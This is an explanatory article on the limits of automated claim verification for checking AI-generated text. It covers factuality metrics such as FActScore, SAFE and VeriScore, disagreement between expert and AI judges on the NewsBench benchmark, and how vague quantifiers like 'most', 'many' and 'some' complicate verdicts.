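# Limits of Automated Claim Verification for Overseeing AI-Generated Text

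## How automated claim verification works and what oversight uses it for

Automated claim verification uses software to judge whether evidence supports a statement. The field developed around the problem of misinformation. *A Systematic Survey of Claim Verification* (Zerong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 studies and identifies FEVER as a milestone. FEVER is a 2018 collection of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences. Some of the claims are true, some are false, and some cannot be settled using Wikipedia. Since 2023, much of the work has shifted to text written by language models. The program that judges the claims, called a claim verifier, is now usually a language model too, with access to a search engine.

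Human checkers cannot keep up with AI-generated text. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that ChatGPT biographies averaged about 155 words and 35 separate facts, and that checking one biography by hand cost $4. Programs check claims far more cheaply, and developers use them to evaluate and train models and to measure the accuracy of what models tell users. Whether the programs' verdicts are reliable enough for these uses depends on the claim. A program that checks dates and birthplaces correctly may still misjudge claims containing "most" or "not", or conclusions that draw on a dozen documents.

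### From a paragraph to a score

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about the Eiffel Tower with this paragraph:

> The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and stands 230 metres tall. It was the tallest structure in the world until 1930. Most Parisian artists opposed its construction, and the city did not at first intend to keep it. It is still a breathtaking sight.

The verifier first extracts atomic claims, which are short statements that a reader should be able to check without the rest of the text. One sentence often contains several. In this example, the opening date and the height share a sentence, but only the date is right. The verifier also has to replace pronouns with what they refer to, because a search engine can't identify the structure from "It was the tallest structure". Extraction can also go wrong. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) illustrates the step with the claim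 "Earth is a blue, flat star", but one of the three atomic claims it lists is that Earth is round, when the original claim says it is flat.

A filter comes next. No document could settle whether the tower is breathtaking, so many verifiers drop that sentence, and some drop vague claims along with it. For each claim that survives, the verifier then retrieves evidence. The system that Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) describe in *VERISCORE* sends the claim itself to Google as a query and keeps the title, link and short preview text of up to ten results. Five claims remain in the example, and they might fare like this:

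| Atomic claim | What a search might turn up | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. | It opened for the World's Fair of 1889 | Supported |
| The Eiffel Tower stands 230 metres tall. | A height of 330 metres | Contradicted |
| The Eiffel Tower was the world's tallest structure until 1930. | The Chrysler Building took the title from it in 1930 | Supported |
| Most Parisian artists opposed the construction of the Eiffel Tower. | A protest letter of 1887 from well-known artists and writers | Undetermined |
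| Paris did not at first intend to keep the Eiffel Tower. | A permit for twenty years, with demolition to follow | Supported |

The last column uses two ideas from semantics, the study of meaning. A sentence's truth conditions are what the world must be like for it to be true. Evidence entails a claim when the claim must be true if the evidence is. If the Chrysler Building took the title from the Eiffel Tower in 1930, the tower held it until then, so the evidence entails the third claim. A height of 330 metres rules out the second claim.

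The twenty-year permit, by contrast, does not strictly entail that the city did not intend to keep the tower, because some councillors may have hoped to extend the permit. Most readers would still accept the claim on that evidence. In practice, "supported" therefore tends to mean that a careful reader would accept the claim, and careful readers can disagree.

The truth of the claim about artists depends on how many artists Paris had and how many of them opposed the tower. A protest letter supplies some names but neither number, so it can't settle the claim. A verifier that only matched "artists" and "opposed" against the letter would still pass it. Passing a claim that should fail is called over-acceptance. The opposite error, over-rejection, is failing a claim that should pass. A verifier would make this error if it rejected the claim about the city's intentions because no search result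 contained the claim's wording.

A claim can be undetermined because some part of it has no evidence for or against it, or because some part has evidence on both sides. Song and colleagues define these cases separately. Their annotators labelled 320 claims from AI-written text and found 55% supported, 40% undetermined because the evidence didn't address some part of the claim, about 2% undetermined because the evidence conflicted, and under 3% contradicted. Because so few claims were contradicted, the three researchers merged everything except "supported" into a single "unsupported" category. This is convenient, but it gives contradicted claims the same label as undetermined ones.

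Finally, the verifier combines its verdicts. The evidence supports three of the five claims, so the paragraph scores 60%. If the opinion had been kept and counted as unsupported, the score would have been 50%. Eldifrawi and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which one false atomic claim makes the whole false, so the height claim alone would make the paragraph false. The same five verdicts can therefore produce different summaries, and none of them shows that the word "most" was part of the problem.

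### FActScore and its successors

The 60% in the example follows the formula that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, the origin of most later systems:

FActScore of a text = atomic claims that the source supports ÷ atomic claims in the text

A model's score is the average over all the texts it produces, excluding prompts it declines to answer. The score measures support, which is narrower than truth. Min and colleagues used Wikipedia as the knowledge source and checked only whether it backed each claim. They stated three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They tested the measure on biographies because these come close to meeting the assumptions, particularly since they contain specific information and little that is vague. This first test therefore largely avoided vague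 claims.

Human judges gave ChatGPT a score of 58% and PerplexityAI, which searched the web, 71%. Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that came within 2% of the human score. But these scores are averages, so a wrongly accepted claim cancels out a wrongly rejected one. A verifier could match the human score closely while misjudging a fair number of individual claims.

The formula also favors short answers, since a model that states one safe fact scores 100%. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, addressed this by adding recall to the score. It extracts claims with a prompt taken from FActScore, rewrites them to clear up vague references, drops those irrelevant to the question, and checks the rest through Google Search instead of Wikipedia. Its score combines precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports,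 with recall, the number of supported claims divided by a target number K and capped at 100%.

Song and colleagues' VeriScore kept the search and the combined score but changed the extraction. It extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, and uses the neighbouring sentences as context so that each claim makes sense alone. Three raters compared its claims with SAFE's in 360 judgments and preferred SAFE's in 26. In VeriScore, K is the median number of claims across the models under test. If K were 4, the Eiffel Tower paragraph would have a precision of 3/5, a recall of 3/4 and a combined score of 0.67. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

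Many verifiers from 2025 and 2026 are search agents, which are language models that choose their own next step instead of following a fixed sequence as older systems did. The agent in *MERMAID* (2026) writes a line of reasoning, calls a search tool, reads the result, and repeats until it reaches a verdict. The agent in *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) groups claims about the same person or thing, immediately judges those where its confidence is high, and searches for evidence on the rest. It needs about 3 searches per answer, compared with 107 for SAFE.

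Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, built an agent to verify a harder kind of text, the long, cited reports that deep research agents write after searching many documents. The verifier reads the whole report for context, plans several queries and summarises the documents it finds. It then searches each document using follow-up questions to recover details the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient and the budget allows, it starts another round. On their own test set, its accuracy was 27.5 percentage points higher than SAFE's.

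More searching does not always improve accuracy. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compared a single search with an agent that could request a second one. Accuracy rose from 38% to 48% on 63 real-world claims from the AVeriTeC collection, but fell from 60% to 56%, a difference of two claims, on 55 climate claims from ClimateCheck. Given ideal evidence, the same model reached 87% on AVeriTeC and 71% on ClimateCheck. The paper concludes that retrieval is the bottleneck. That fits AVeriTeC better than ClimateCheck, where nearly three in ten verdicts still disagreed with the reference answer even when the model had the right documents.

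### What oversight uses verifiers for

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI output that people could not check unaided, because there is too much of it or because it is too hard. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to Amodei and colleagues (2016), who meant getting the most out of limited human supervision during training, and to Bowman and colleagues (2022), who applied it to systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. *LLM Wardens* (2026) lists several proposals, including having two strong models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge and training models to criticise the output of others.

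Claim verification mostly addresses the volume of AI-generated text. A person can easily look up the height of the Eiffel Tower, but not check every sentence a chatbot writes in a day. Claims in research reports are also harder to check, and there the method runs into what *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as a dependency trap: people want help from AI where their own judgment is weak, yet they need that judgment to know whether the help is any good. Claim verifiers face this trap because the gold labels, the verdicts that count as correct when researchers score a verifier, usually come from people, who can be wrong.

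*Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. The labs have, however, documented some uses of claim verifiers, which are more modest tools than these protocols.

The simplest use is scoring models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, describes a version of the pipeline run by o3, an earlier OpenAI model. o3 listed the factual claims in each answer, then used a browsing tool to check them in batches of ten, marking each one true, false or unsure. On prompts from FActScore and from LongFact, a similar set of questions, the GPT-5 reasoning model made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 itself.

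Developers can also use verdicts to train models. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, sped up VeriScore to under five seconds per answer and used its verdicts as part of the reward in reinforcement learning, which reinforces behaviour that scores well. The share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23 percentage points across six test sets.

There is less evidence on the third use, monitoring deployed output. OpenAI used a grader with web access to check answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows incorrect-claim rates of 4.5% for the GPT-5 reasoning model and 12.7% for o3. The grader measured a sample of answers rather than checking each one before a user saw it. OpenAI has continued to take such measurements. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026),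 an October update, lists an evaluation of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and another of cases that users flagged.

People who independently judged the claims that the production grader had extracted agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, which may be right. Still, disagreement on a quarter of verdicts is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%, so it is unclear how far to trust such figures. The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either figure alone, provided that the grader errs equally on both. It would be less reliable if one model wrote more claims of a kind that the grader misjudges.

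### Random and systematic error

A verifier's random errors vary in direction from run to run without a pattern, while its systematic errors go in the same direction whenever it checks the same kind of claim. An overall accuracy figure does not distinguish between the two.

Suppose a verifier judges 900 simple claims and 100 hard ones. It gets 95% of the simple claims and 55% of the hard ones right, for 855 + 55 = 910 correct verdicts, or 91% overall. That figure looks respectable but hides how poorly the verifier does on hard claims, where it is barely better than a coin flip. Those claims, a tenth of the total, account for half of its 90 errors. An evaluation with a smaller share of hard claims would have produced an even higher figure.

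Running the verifier again would help if its errors on the hard claims were random, so that each run had an independent 55% chance of being right about each claim. A majority vote over 101 runs would then be right about 84% of the time. But if the verifier treats any sign of opposition as proof that "most" people were opposed, it will wrongly pass the same 45 claims in every run, and a majority vote will still be right only 55% of the time. Agreement between runs shows that a verifier is consistent, but a biased verifier can easily be consistent too.

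Zheng and colleagues measured this tendency to over-accept claims using the false support rate, the share of unsupported claims that a verifier passes as supported. On FaStFact-Bench, a test set with human labels, the small open model Qwen3-8B had a false support rate of 90% without search or special training. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, also without search, had a rate of 42%. Search alone did not solve the problem, since SAFE, which uses search, had a rate of 66%. Their trained agent reduced the rate to 36%.

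This bias is easy to miss in a single number, so researchers report several. If the evidence supports 50 of the 100 hard claims in the example, a verifier that passes those 50 and 45 of the other 50 has the same 55% accuracy. Its scores on the usual measures are as follows.

- Precision is the share of a verifier's verdicts of one kind that are correct. Of its 95 "supported" verdicts 50 are right, so precision for that label is 53%. For "unsupported" it is 100%, since all five such verdicts are right.
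- Recall is the share of the claims deserving a verdict that receive it. For "supported" it is 100%. For "unsupported" it is 10%, because the verifier catches only 5 of the 50.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which pulls the result towards the lower value. It comes to 0.69 for "supported" and 0.18 for "unsupported". Their plain average, macro-F1, is 0.44.

"Precision" and "recall" here describe the verifier, although FActScore and VeriScore use the same words to describe the text being checked. Macro-F1 gives every label equal weight, while weighted F1 gives common labels more. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge sorted the sources that chatbots cite into six types. It reached a weighted F1 of 0.81 and a macro-F1 of 0.75, so it did worse on the rarer types.

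Chance-corrected agreement answers a different worry, that two judges can agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa compares two judges and is defined as

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what the judges would reach if each handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than luck. The verifier above passes 95% of the hard claims and the gold labels pass 50%, so chance alone would produce agreement on half of them. Its kappa is (0.55 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 0.10. Krippendorff's alpha has a similar purpose but starts from disagreement: it is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It allows any number of judges and copes with missing labels. The experts in the work of Wilde and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.83 when they sorted sources into the same six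 types.

None of these agreement measures establishes that the judges are right. Huang and colleagues point out that agreement between annotators cannot reveal a blind spot they all share. In a small example from the survey by Zerong and colleagues, two annotators relabelled 50 health claims and tended to depart from the original labels in the same direction. Each matched the original labels on 38 claims (76%, a kappa of about 0.63). The first annotator changed "not enough information" to "refuted" or "partially refuted" seven times and the second did so six times, while each made the opposite change only once.

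## "Most": expert fact-checkers and an AI judge on news answers

The experts who classified the types of sources that chatbots cite agreed well with each other. Wilde and colleagues also asked fact-checkers whether the claims in chatbots' political answers were true, and these experts agreed much less. Wilde and colleagues illustrate why with a claim that begins with "most".

### From news answer to label

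Their benchmark, NewsBench, uses the familiar pipeline but keeps only the extracted claims that pass four tests. A claim must make sense by itself, be specific enough to check, contain only one assertion, and mean what the original answer meant, with nothing added or left out.

Two groups of experts produced the gold labels. Subject specialists with fact-checking experience wrote the labelling standard, and at least two of them judged each claim in the test set. When they disagreed, someone from a more senior group chose the label. That group includes senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders. The specialists saw each claim with the user's question, the whole answer and its date, and looked for evidence in outside sources.

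NewsBench uses only two labels. A claim is "false" if evidence clearly contradicts it and "true" otherwise, even if it is ambiguous or informed people legitimately disagree about it. This suits journalism, where calling a statement false is an accusation that needs proof. But it also means that a claim the evidence leaves open passes in NewsBench. The same claim fails in VeriScore, which counts undetermined claims as unsupported, even if both systems find the same documents.

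Even with this lenient rule, the specialists reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.47 on about 200 calibration claims and 0.39 on about 300 test claims. An alpha of 0.39 means that they disagreed 61% as often as chance would predict. If a fifth of their labels were "false", two experts would disagree on 32% of claims by chance, so the specialists would have disagreed on about 20%. Experts agreed more, with an alpha of 0.72, when they judged whether an answer was politically neutral. Wilde and colleagues concluded from the specialists' recorded reasons that they mostly disagreed about how strictly to apply the standard and seldom about the facts.

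### The judge's "false" verdicts

The AI judge is an agent that runs on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, receives the same context as the specialists and can search the web. Against the gold labels it reached a macro-F1 of 0.69 and a weighted F1 of 0.75. The published averages imply that it leans towards rejecting too many claims, since it passed around three-quarters of the claims with a gold label of "true" and only about half of its "false" verdicts matched the gold label.

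Corrected for chance, the judge's agreement with the gold labels is a kappa of roughly 0.4, close to the alpha of 0.39 between specialists. This comparison slightly overstates how well the judge does relative to a specialist. Each specialist's own vote helps set the gold label, so a specialist scored against those labels would do better than 0.39.

Some of the judge's apparent over-rejection may be due to mistakes by the experts. A later review, drawing on senior fact-checking expertise, examined more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous, with an identifiable technical or evidential problem. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Including the verdicts that the experts had agreed with from the start, Wilde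 and colleagues count about 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts as correct or defensible. Together, the two percentages imply that the experts had initially disagreed with about three in eight of those verdicts.

However, the 85% and the F1 score rest on different standards. The labelling rule treats an ambiguous claim as true, so a judge that calls one false breaks the rule, even if its reasons are defensible. The review counts the same verdict in the judge's favour. It also covered only disputes in which the judge was stricter than the experts, so it could not reveal false claims that both had passed. The Iran example is clearer because a single remaining restriction makes "all" false, whereas no single state can refute a claim about "most" states.

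The test-set figures also don't carry over to everyday answers. Wilde and colleagues ran the judge on about 12,500 answers from four models, and the average share of claims it flagged ranged from 0.85% for GPT-5.5 to 4.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. If the judge rejected a quarter of all true claims in these answers, it would have flagged far more, so the test set must contain a much higher share of difficult claims. Claude's answers contained 17 claims on average, and 41% of its answers had at least one flag, which was enough to fail the whole answer. GPT-5.5's lead is harder to interpret because the same model does part of the judging.

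### Counting the states

Wilde and colleagues use this claim, dated 11 May 2026, as their illustration: "Most states openly say the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit". They say experts may reasonably disagree on whether the evidence is sufficient for "most states". The United Nations has 193 members, so a bare majority is 97.

Before counting to 97, a fact-checker has to decide which governments and statements count. The 193 members are the obvious set, but the UN also has two observer states, the Holy See and Palestine, and the claim might concern only governments that take part in the debate about reform. "Openly say" might require a speech by a country's own minister, or a signature on a regional bloc's joint statement might be enough. A call for more seats may not amount to alleging a "serious legitimacy deficit", since a government can want a seat without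 thinking the Council illegitimate. Many governments may also have said nothing on the subject.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 states have made the criticism in their own name, 40 more have only signed a joint statement containing it, 15 have individually rejected it, and 68 have said nothing.

| What counts as openly saying it | Which states belong in the total | Share | More than half? |
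|---|---|---|---|
| Own statement | All members | 70 of 193 (36%) | No |
| Own or joint statement | All members | 110 of 193 (57%) | Yes |
| Own statement | States that spoke individually, for or against | 70 of 85 (82%) | Yes |
| Own or joint statement | States that took any position | 110 of 125 (88%) | Yes |

Two careful experts could agree about every speech and signature and still give the claim opposite labels. Read literally, the claim settles one of these choices. A silent state does not openly say anything, so it belongs in the total and counts against the claim. But people often leave cases out of the total without noticing. "Most people liked the film" is about the people who saw it, and a reader might similarly take "most states" to mean most states with a view.

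Coverage, the share of those 193 states that the evidence includes, causes a separate problem. Suppose a verifier finds the positions of 60 states, 50 of which make the criticism. The final count could be anywhere from 50 to 183, so the claim is undetermined. Proving it requires finding 97 states that have made the criticism, while refuting it requires finding 97 that have not. Refuting it is harder because governments do not announce that they have stayed silent, and a search engine mostly returns the ones that spoke. A verifier that treated its 60 states as a fair sample would calculate a share of 83% and pass the claim. That would be over-acceptance under the three-way scheme, although NewsBench's rule would also pass the claim because nothing clearly contradicts it.

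The specificity filter evidently did not remove this claim. The claim is specific in the sense that one can check each state's record, but the wording does not make clear which records would count as "most".

### "Most" and "more than half"

Now suppose that everyone accepts one way of counting and the total is in. Formal semantics, which describes meaning with the tools of logic, offers an exact rule for the last step. "Most A are B" is true when more As are B than are not B:

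|A ∩ B| > |A − B|

Here A is the set of states, B is the set of those who openly make the criticism, and the vertical bars stand for the number of members. A ∩ B contains the states that make the criticism, and A − B contains the states that do not. The claim is true if 97 states make the criticism and 96 do not, and false if those numbers are reversed.

This treatment belongs to generalized quantifier theory, in which a quantifier expresses a relation between two sets. Hackl (2009), in *On the grammar and processing of proportional quantifiers*, credits Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper (1981) with showing that "most" needs such a relation. "Every" can be defined without one, since "Every state objects" means that each thing in the world, if it is a state, objects. Replacing "each thing" with "most things" fails because most things in the world are not states, which makes the conditional trivially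 true of them, whatever the states do. Replacing "if" with "and" also fails, because it would require most things in the world to be states that object, which is never the case. Comparing the set of states directly with the set of things that object avoids both problems.

On this definition, "most" and "more than half" are equivalent. Experiments on whether people treat them that way have gone in both directions.

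Hackl had 20 students listen to a sentence such as "Most of the dots are blue", or the same sentence with "more than half", and then press the space bar to uncover two rows of dots, two or three dots at a time. Each display had 10 to 12 dots, and one dot made the difference between true and false. The students were about equally accurate with both phrases and took about equally long overall, but they got through the early screens faster with "most". Hackl suggests that people who hear "most" keep track of which colour is ahead, while people who hear "more than half" count towards half of the total. Talmina, Kochari and Szymanik repeated the experiment in *Quantifiers and verification strategies*, and their results differed in several respects. In their data "more than half" took longer overall, which casts some doubt on Hackl's finding that the overall times were about equal.

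The clearest evidence that "most" requires only a bare majority comes from *The Meaning of 'Most'*, by Pietroski, Lidz and colleagues. They showed 12 adults 360 displays of yellow and blue dots, for a fifth of a second each, and asked whether most of the dots were yellow. When each colour had its own column, so that people could see which was longer, they accepted ten yellow dots against nine blue as "most" in 94% of trials. In the other layouts, people made more errors as the numbers got closer, in the pattern expected if one extra dot were enough and the only obstacle were imprecise perception. Pietroski and colleagues infer that a bare majority is what the word means, and that the common impression of "significantly more than half" comes from how people use it in conversation.

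Writers seem to save "most" for more than a slim majority. Solt (2016), in *On measurement and quantification*, found in a large collection of texts that "most" is very rare for shares between 50% and 55%, and most frequent at 80–85%. Solt had earlier pointed out that "Most Americans are female" is an odd way to report that women made up 50.7% of the American population in 2008, while "More than half of Americans are female" is fine. But a sentence can be true even if it is poorly worded, so these usage patterns don't show that "most" is false for a slim majority.

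A more direct method is to give people an exact percentage and ask whether the sentence is true. Ramotowska, Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues did this in *Most, but not more than half, is proportion-dependent*, using invented nouns and adjectives so that people's knowledge of the world couldn't affect their answers. They estimated a threshold for each of 71 people, the percentage at which that person switched from "false" to "true". The average was 50% for "more than half" and 53% for "most". Nearly everyone's threshold for "more than half" was 50%, whereas some people's threshold for "most" was between 50% and 70%. People also answered more slowly for "most" when the percentage was close to 50, but not for "more than half".

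Denić and Szymanik, in *Are most and more than half truth-conditionally equivalent?*, then tested whether the higher threshold is part of the word's meaning or merely something that it suggests. Their test relies on negation, because suggestions of this kind usually vanish there. "John ate a cookie or an apple" suggests that he did not eat both. "John didn't eat a cookie or an apple" does not become true if he ate both, so the suggestion has gone. If "significantly more than half" were only a suggestion, then "most" should fall back to 50% in a negative sentence. They ran one experiment with 165 people and another with 235, and obtained these average thresholds, with standard deviations in brackets:

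| Sentence | "More than half" | "Most" |
|---|---|---|
| … of the birlers are enciad | 48.4 (2.1) | 51.7 (7.2) |
| It is not the case that … of the birlers are enciad | 47.3 (4.4) | 51.0 (8.9) |
| Each boy puggled … of his entands | 48.7 (2.3) | 55.9 (9.4) |
| No boy puggled … of his entands | 48.6 (1.5) | 54.8 (14.3) |

(Because of the percentages shown, a person with a true threshold of 50 would be estimated at 49.) "Most" kept its higher threshold under negation, which suggests that the two expressions differ in meaning. The average thresholds differ by only a few points. The spread matters more for fact-checking, and people's thresholds varied far more for "most" than for "more than half". People were also less consistent with their own thresholds when a percentage was close to the threshold.

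Denić and Szymanik therefore propose that "most A are B" is true when |A ∩ B| > r × |A|, where the context sets r at 0.5 or higher but below 1. With r at 0.5, the claim about the Security Council needs 97 states. It needs 103 at the average threshold of 53% that Ramotowska and colleagues found, and 136 for someone with a threshold of 70%. Competent readers who accept the same count can therefore still disagree about the claim if the total is anywhere from 97 to 135. Only the lower limit is sharp, because a total below 97 is not "most" for anyone who follows the definition.

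The results of the dot experiments and the percentage experiments may each hold for their own task. Sarafoglou, Giacobello and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Representations Stable?*, gave 178 people both kinds of task and found that the variation between people and the vagueness of the words changed with the task. They also reanalysed data from 63 people who had done a sentence task twice, and found that thresholds had shifted between sessions, although each person kept the quantifiers in the same order. A fact-checker who reads reports and tallies does something closer to the percentage task, where the meaning of "most" is less settled.

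Researchers also disagree about whether "most" requires a majority. "John read the most books" does not require one, since it is true if he read five out of ten and nobody else read more than four. Kotek, Sudo and Hackl (2015) present evidence that "Most of the dots are blue" is ambiguous and also has a reading of this sort. Hunter, Lidz and colleagues dispute this conclusion in *On how verification tasks are related to verification procedures*. If Kotek and colleagues are right, 80 critical states could occasionally count as "most" when 60 disagree and 53 are silent.

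Language models can use "most" differently from people. In *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025) showed pictures of squares and circles to 240 people in six languages and to five models, and asked which quantifier best fitted the squares. People chose "most" most often when they judged the share to be 91–100%, perhaps partly because "all" was not an option. Two reasoning models, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, chose it most often for shares somewhere between 51% and 70%. GPT-4o even used it for shares below half, which are not majorities. These models are older than NewsBench's judge, and choosing a word for a picture is different from checking one against documents. But if newer models use the word in the same way, a chatbot may write "most" for 55%, an AI judge may accept it, and a reader may assume the share is nearer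 90%.

That would be over-acceptance, whereas NewsBench's judge tends to over-reject. The two findings are compatible because Wilde and colleagues' figures cover all kinds of claims together. The figures show that the experts and the judge differ in strictness, and "most states" is one example of how. No one has measured how often "most" causes the disagreement, or whether the judge is too strict or too lenient on it.

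### Verdicts on a borderline claim

Suppose the agreed total is 105 states out of 193, or 54%. This is a borderline case for "most", and the doubt no longer comes from missing evidence. Philosophers disagree about how to treat such cases, and their theories imply different actions for a verifier.

Supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, considers every acceptable place to draw the border. A claim is true if it holds for all of them, false if it fails for all of them, and otherwise neither. With 105 states, the claim is true if the border is at 50% and false if it is at 60%, so it is neither. "Undetermined" is then the correct final verdict, and searching for more evidence would not help.

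On a degree theory, a sentence can be partly true. In *Most quantifiers have many meanings*, Ramotowska, Haaf and colleagues (2024) mention Lotfi Zadeh's proposal to give quantified sentences truth values anywhere between 0 and 1. The claim might be true to degree 0.4 with 105 states and 0.95 with 150. A verifier could report that number or add it to a factuality score as partial credit. It would need a cut-off to return a plain "true" or "false", and people could disagree about it just as they disagreed about "most".

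Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, hold that "most" has an exact boundary that nobody can discover. On this view, the claim about 105 states is either true or false. When two experts disagree about it, one of them is wrong, and the gold label may be wrong too, with no way to find out. A cautious verifier would again answer "undetermined", this time because it cannot know whether the claim is true.

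Under NewsBench's rule, a claim is "true" if nothing clearly contradicts it. Nothing clearly contradicts "Most states openly say this" or its negation, so NewsBench labels both "true". Two chatbots could therefore give opposite answers and both get full marks, whereas a judge that required positive proof would fail both.

### Would stricter guidelines remove the disagreement?

If experts differ mainly over strictness, the obvious remedy is to tell them how strict to be. A guideline could specify that "most" means more than half of the UN's members, that silent states belong in the total, and that a joint statement counts. There is good evidence that such guidance works. When Wilde and colleagues refined their guidelines for classifying sources, alpha rose from 0.74 to 0.82 and held up on new material. The narrow spread for "more than half" in the percentage experiments also suggests that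 people converge when the wording includes a number. And if, as Sarafoglou and colleagues report, a person's own threshold drifts over time, a written rule would at least keep it fixed.

Stricter guidelines would probably reduce the disagreement, but the record of the factuality guidelines suggests they would not remove it.

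## "Many", "few" and "likely": vague words matched to numbers

A guideline for "most" can start with a threshold of half, because people rarely accept the word for a smaller share, but "many" and "few" have no comparable threshold. A verifier checking "Many hospitals reported shortages" may find exactly how many did and still be unable to determine whether that number counts as "many".

### Many compared with what?

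The linguist Barbara Partee argued in 1988 that both words have two readings. On the cardinal reading, "Ben had many girlfriends before he got married" means that the number of girlfriends was large. On the proportional reading, "Chris ate many of the 12 muffins" means that he ate a large share of them. Schöller and Franke (2015), in *Semantic values as latent parameters*, write the two readings of "Many A are B" in the same notation as the definition of "most":

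- Cardinal: |A ∩ B| ≥ x
- Proportional: |A ∩ B| ÷ |A| ≥ k

"Many" can mean a large number (the cardinal reading) or a large share (the proportional reading), and "few" can mean a small number or a small share. The choice of reading can decide the verdict. Suppose that 50,000 of 5 million vaccinated people report a headache. "Many vaccinated people reported headaches" is plausible on the cardinal reading, since 50,000 is a lot of people, but hardly plausible on the proportional reading, since 50,000 is only 1% of those vaccinated. A verifier could retrieve both figures and still be unable to determine which reading the writer intended.

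Neither formula gives a value for x or k, and the value depends on the situation. LibreTexts' *Two types of quantifiers* uses voter turnout as an example. In a country where 80% of citizens normally vote, people might say that "few" voted if turnout fell below 60%. In a city where less than 20% normally vote in local elections, 40% might count as "many".

What the two cases share is a comparison with what people expected. Herbert Clark suggested in 1991 that "few" and "many" express such a comparison, and Tim Fernando and Hans Kamp turned the idea into a formula in 1996. For the cardinal reading of "many", it sets

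x = the smallest number n for which P(count ≤ n) > θ

Here P describes what people expect for a comparison class, the similar cases they have in mind. The threshold θ is part of the word's meaning and is the same for every comparison class. Suppose θ is 0.75, and people expect 74% of large hospitals to receive at most 39 complaints a year and 76% to receive at most 40. "The hospital received many complaints" is then true if it received 40 or more. If people expect 76% of small clinics to receive at most 6 complaints, and fewer than 75% to receive at most 5, then 6 complaints are enough to count as "many" for a clinic.

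Schöller and Franke tested whether a single θ could explain how people use each word. They chose 15 everyday quantities, such as the burgers a man eats in a month or the pages in a book. One group of 80 people rated how likely different amounts were, which gave an estimate of P. Another 350 people judged whether "few" or "many" described a given amount well, and 60 more read a sentence with one of the words and picked the amount they thought the speaker meant. From these answers, Schöller and Franke estimated the range of plausible thresholds for each quantity.

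No single value fell within all 15 ranges for either word, but a value of about 0.75 was plausible for "many" for 11 of the quantities, and a value below 0.01 was plausible for "few" for 13. In one exception, people called fairly ordinary numbers of cigarettes "many", perhaps because they compared them with how much a person ought to smoke. In another, the thresholds were also unusually low for the number of years a man had lived with his parents before moving out, possibly because people disagreed about whether to compare him with those who leave as children or as adults. In another paper, *How many manys?*, Schöller and Franke concluded that a single threshold for both the cardinal and the proportional use of "many" is still defensible.

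If this account is even roughly right, a verifier needs more than evidence about the claim itself. A search to check "The hospital received many complaints" may show that there were 45, but the verifier also needs the usual number for similar hospitals. Without that figure, it could accept such claims too often by comparing large hospitals with small clinics, or reject them too often by comparing small clinics with large hospitals.

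### "Some" and what readers infer from it

"Some" has a much clearer literal meaning, "at least one". If all 40 patients in a trial improved, "Some patients improved" is true. Yet most readers would conclude that others did not, because a writer who knew that everyone had improved would normally have written "all".

Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature. As *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it arises when a speaker uses the weaker of two words on a scale and the listener infers that the stronger one does not apply. "Some" and "all" form one scale, and "warm" and "hot" form another. The inference is not part of the literal meaning, since a writer can cancel it without contradiction: "Some patients improved. In fact, all of them did."

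If a source reads "All 40 patients improved", a verifier that checks only entailment will pass the claim "Some patients improved". The verdict is logically correct, but a reader who sees only the claim and the verdict "supported" will probably believe, wrongly, that some patients did not improve.

In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue that verifiers built on formal logic pass some misleading claims by design. In these systems, a language model translates sentences into logical formulas and another program checks whether the claim follows from verified facts. Suppose the only verified fact is that tariffs for France will rise by 10%. In logic, A entails "A or B", so the system would pass the claim that tariffs will rise by 10% for either France or some other European countries. Readers would take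 that to mean the other countries might face the increase, although no evidence suggests it.

Splitting a text into atomic claims can hide the problem further. Chan and colleagues give the example "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her". Readers infer that the fight came first and probably contributed to the decision. If John had made up his mind a week before the fight, a verifier could still split the sentence into a fight and a decision, find both true, and give the sentence a perfect score. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, notes that splitting a claim may preserve its truth but lose its implicature.

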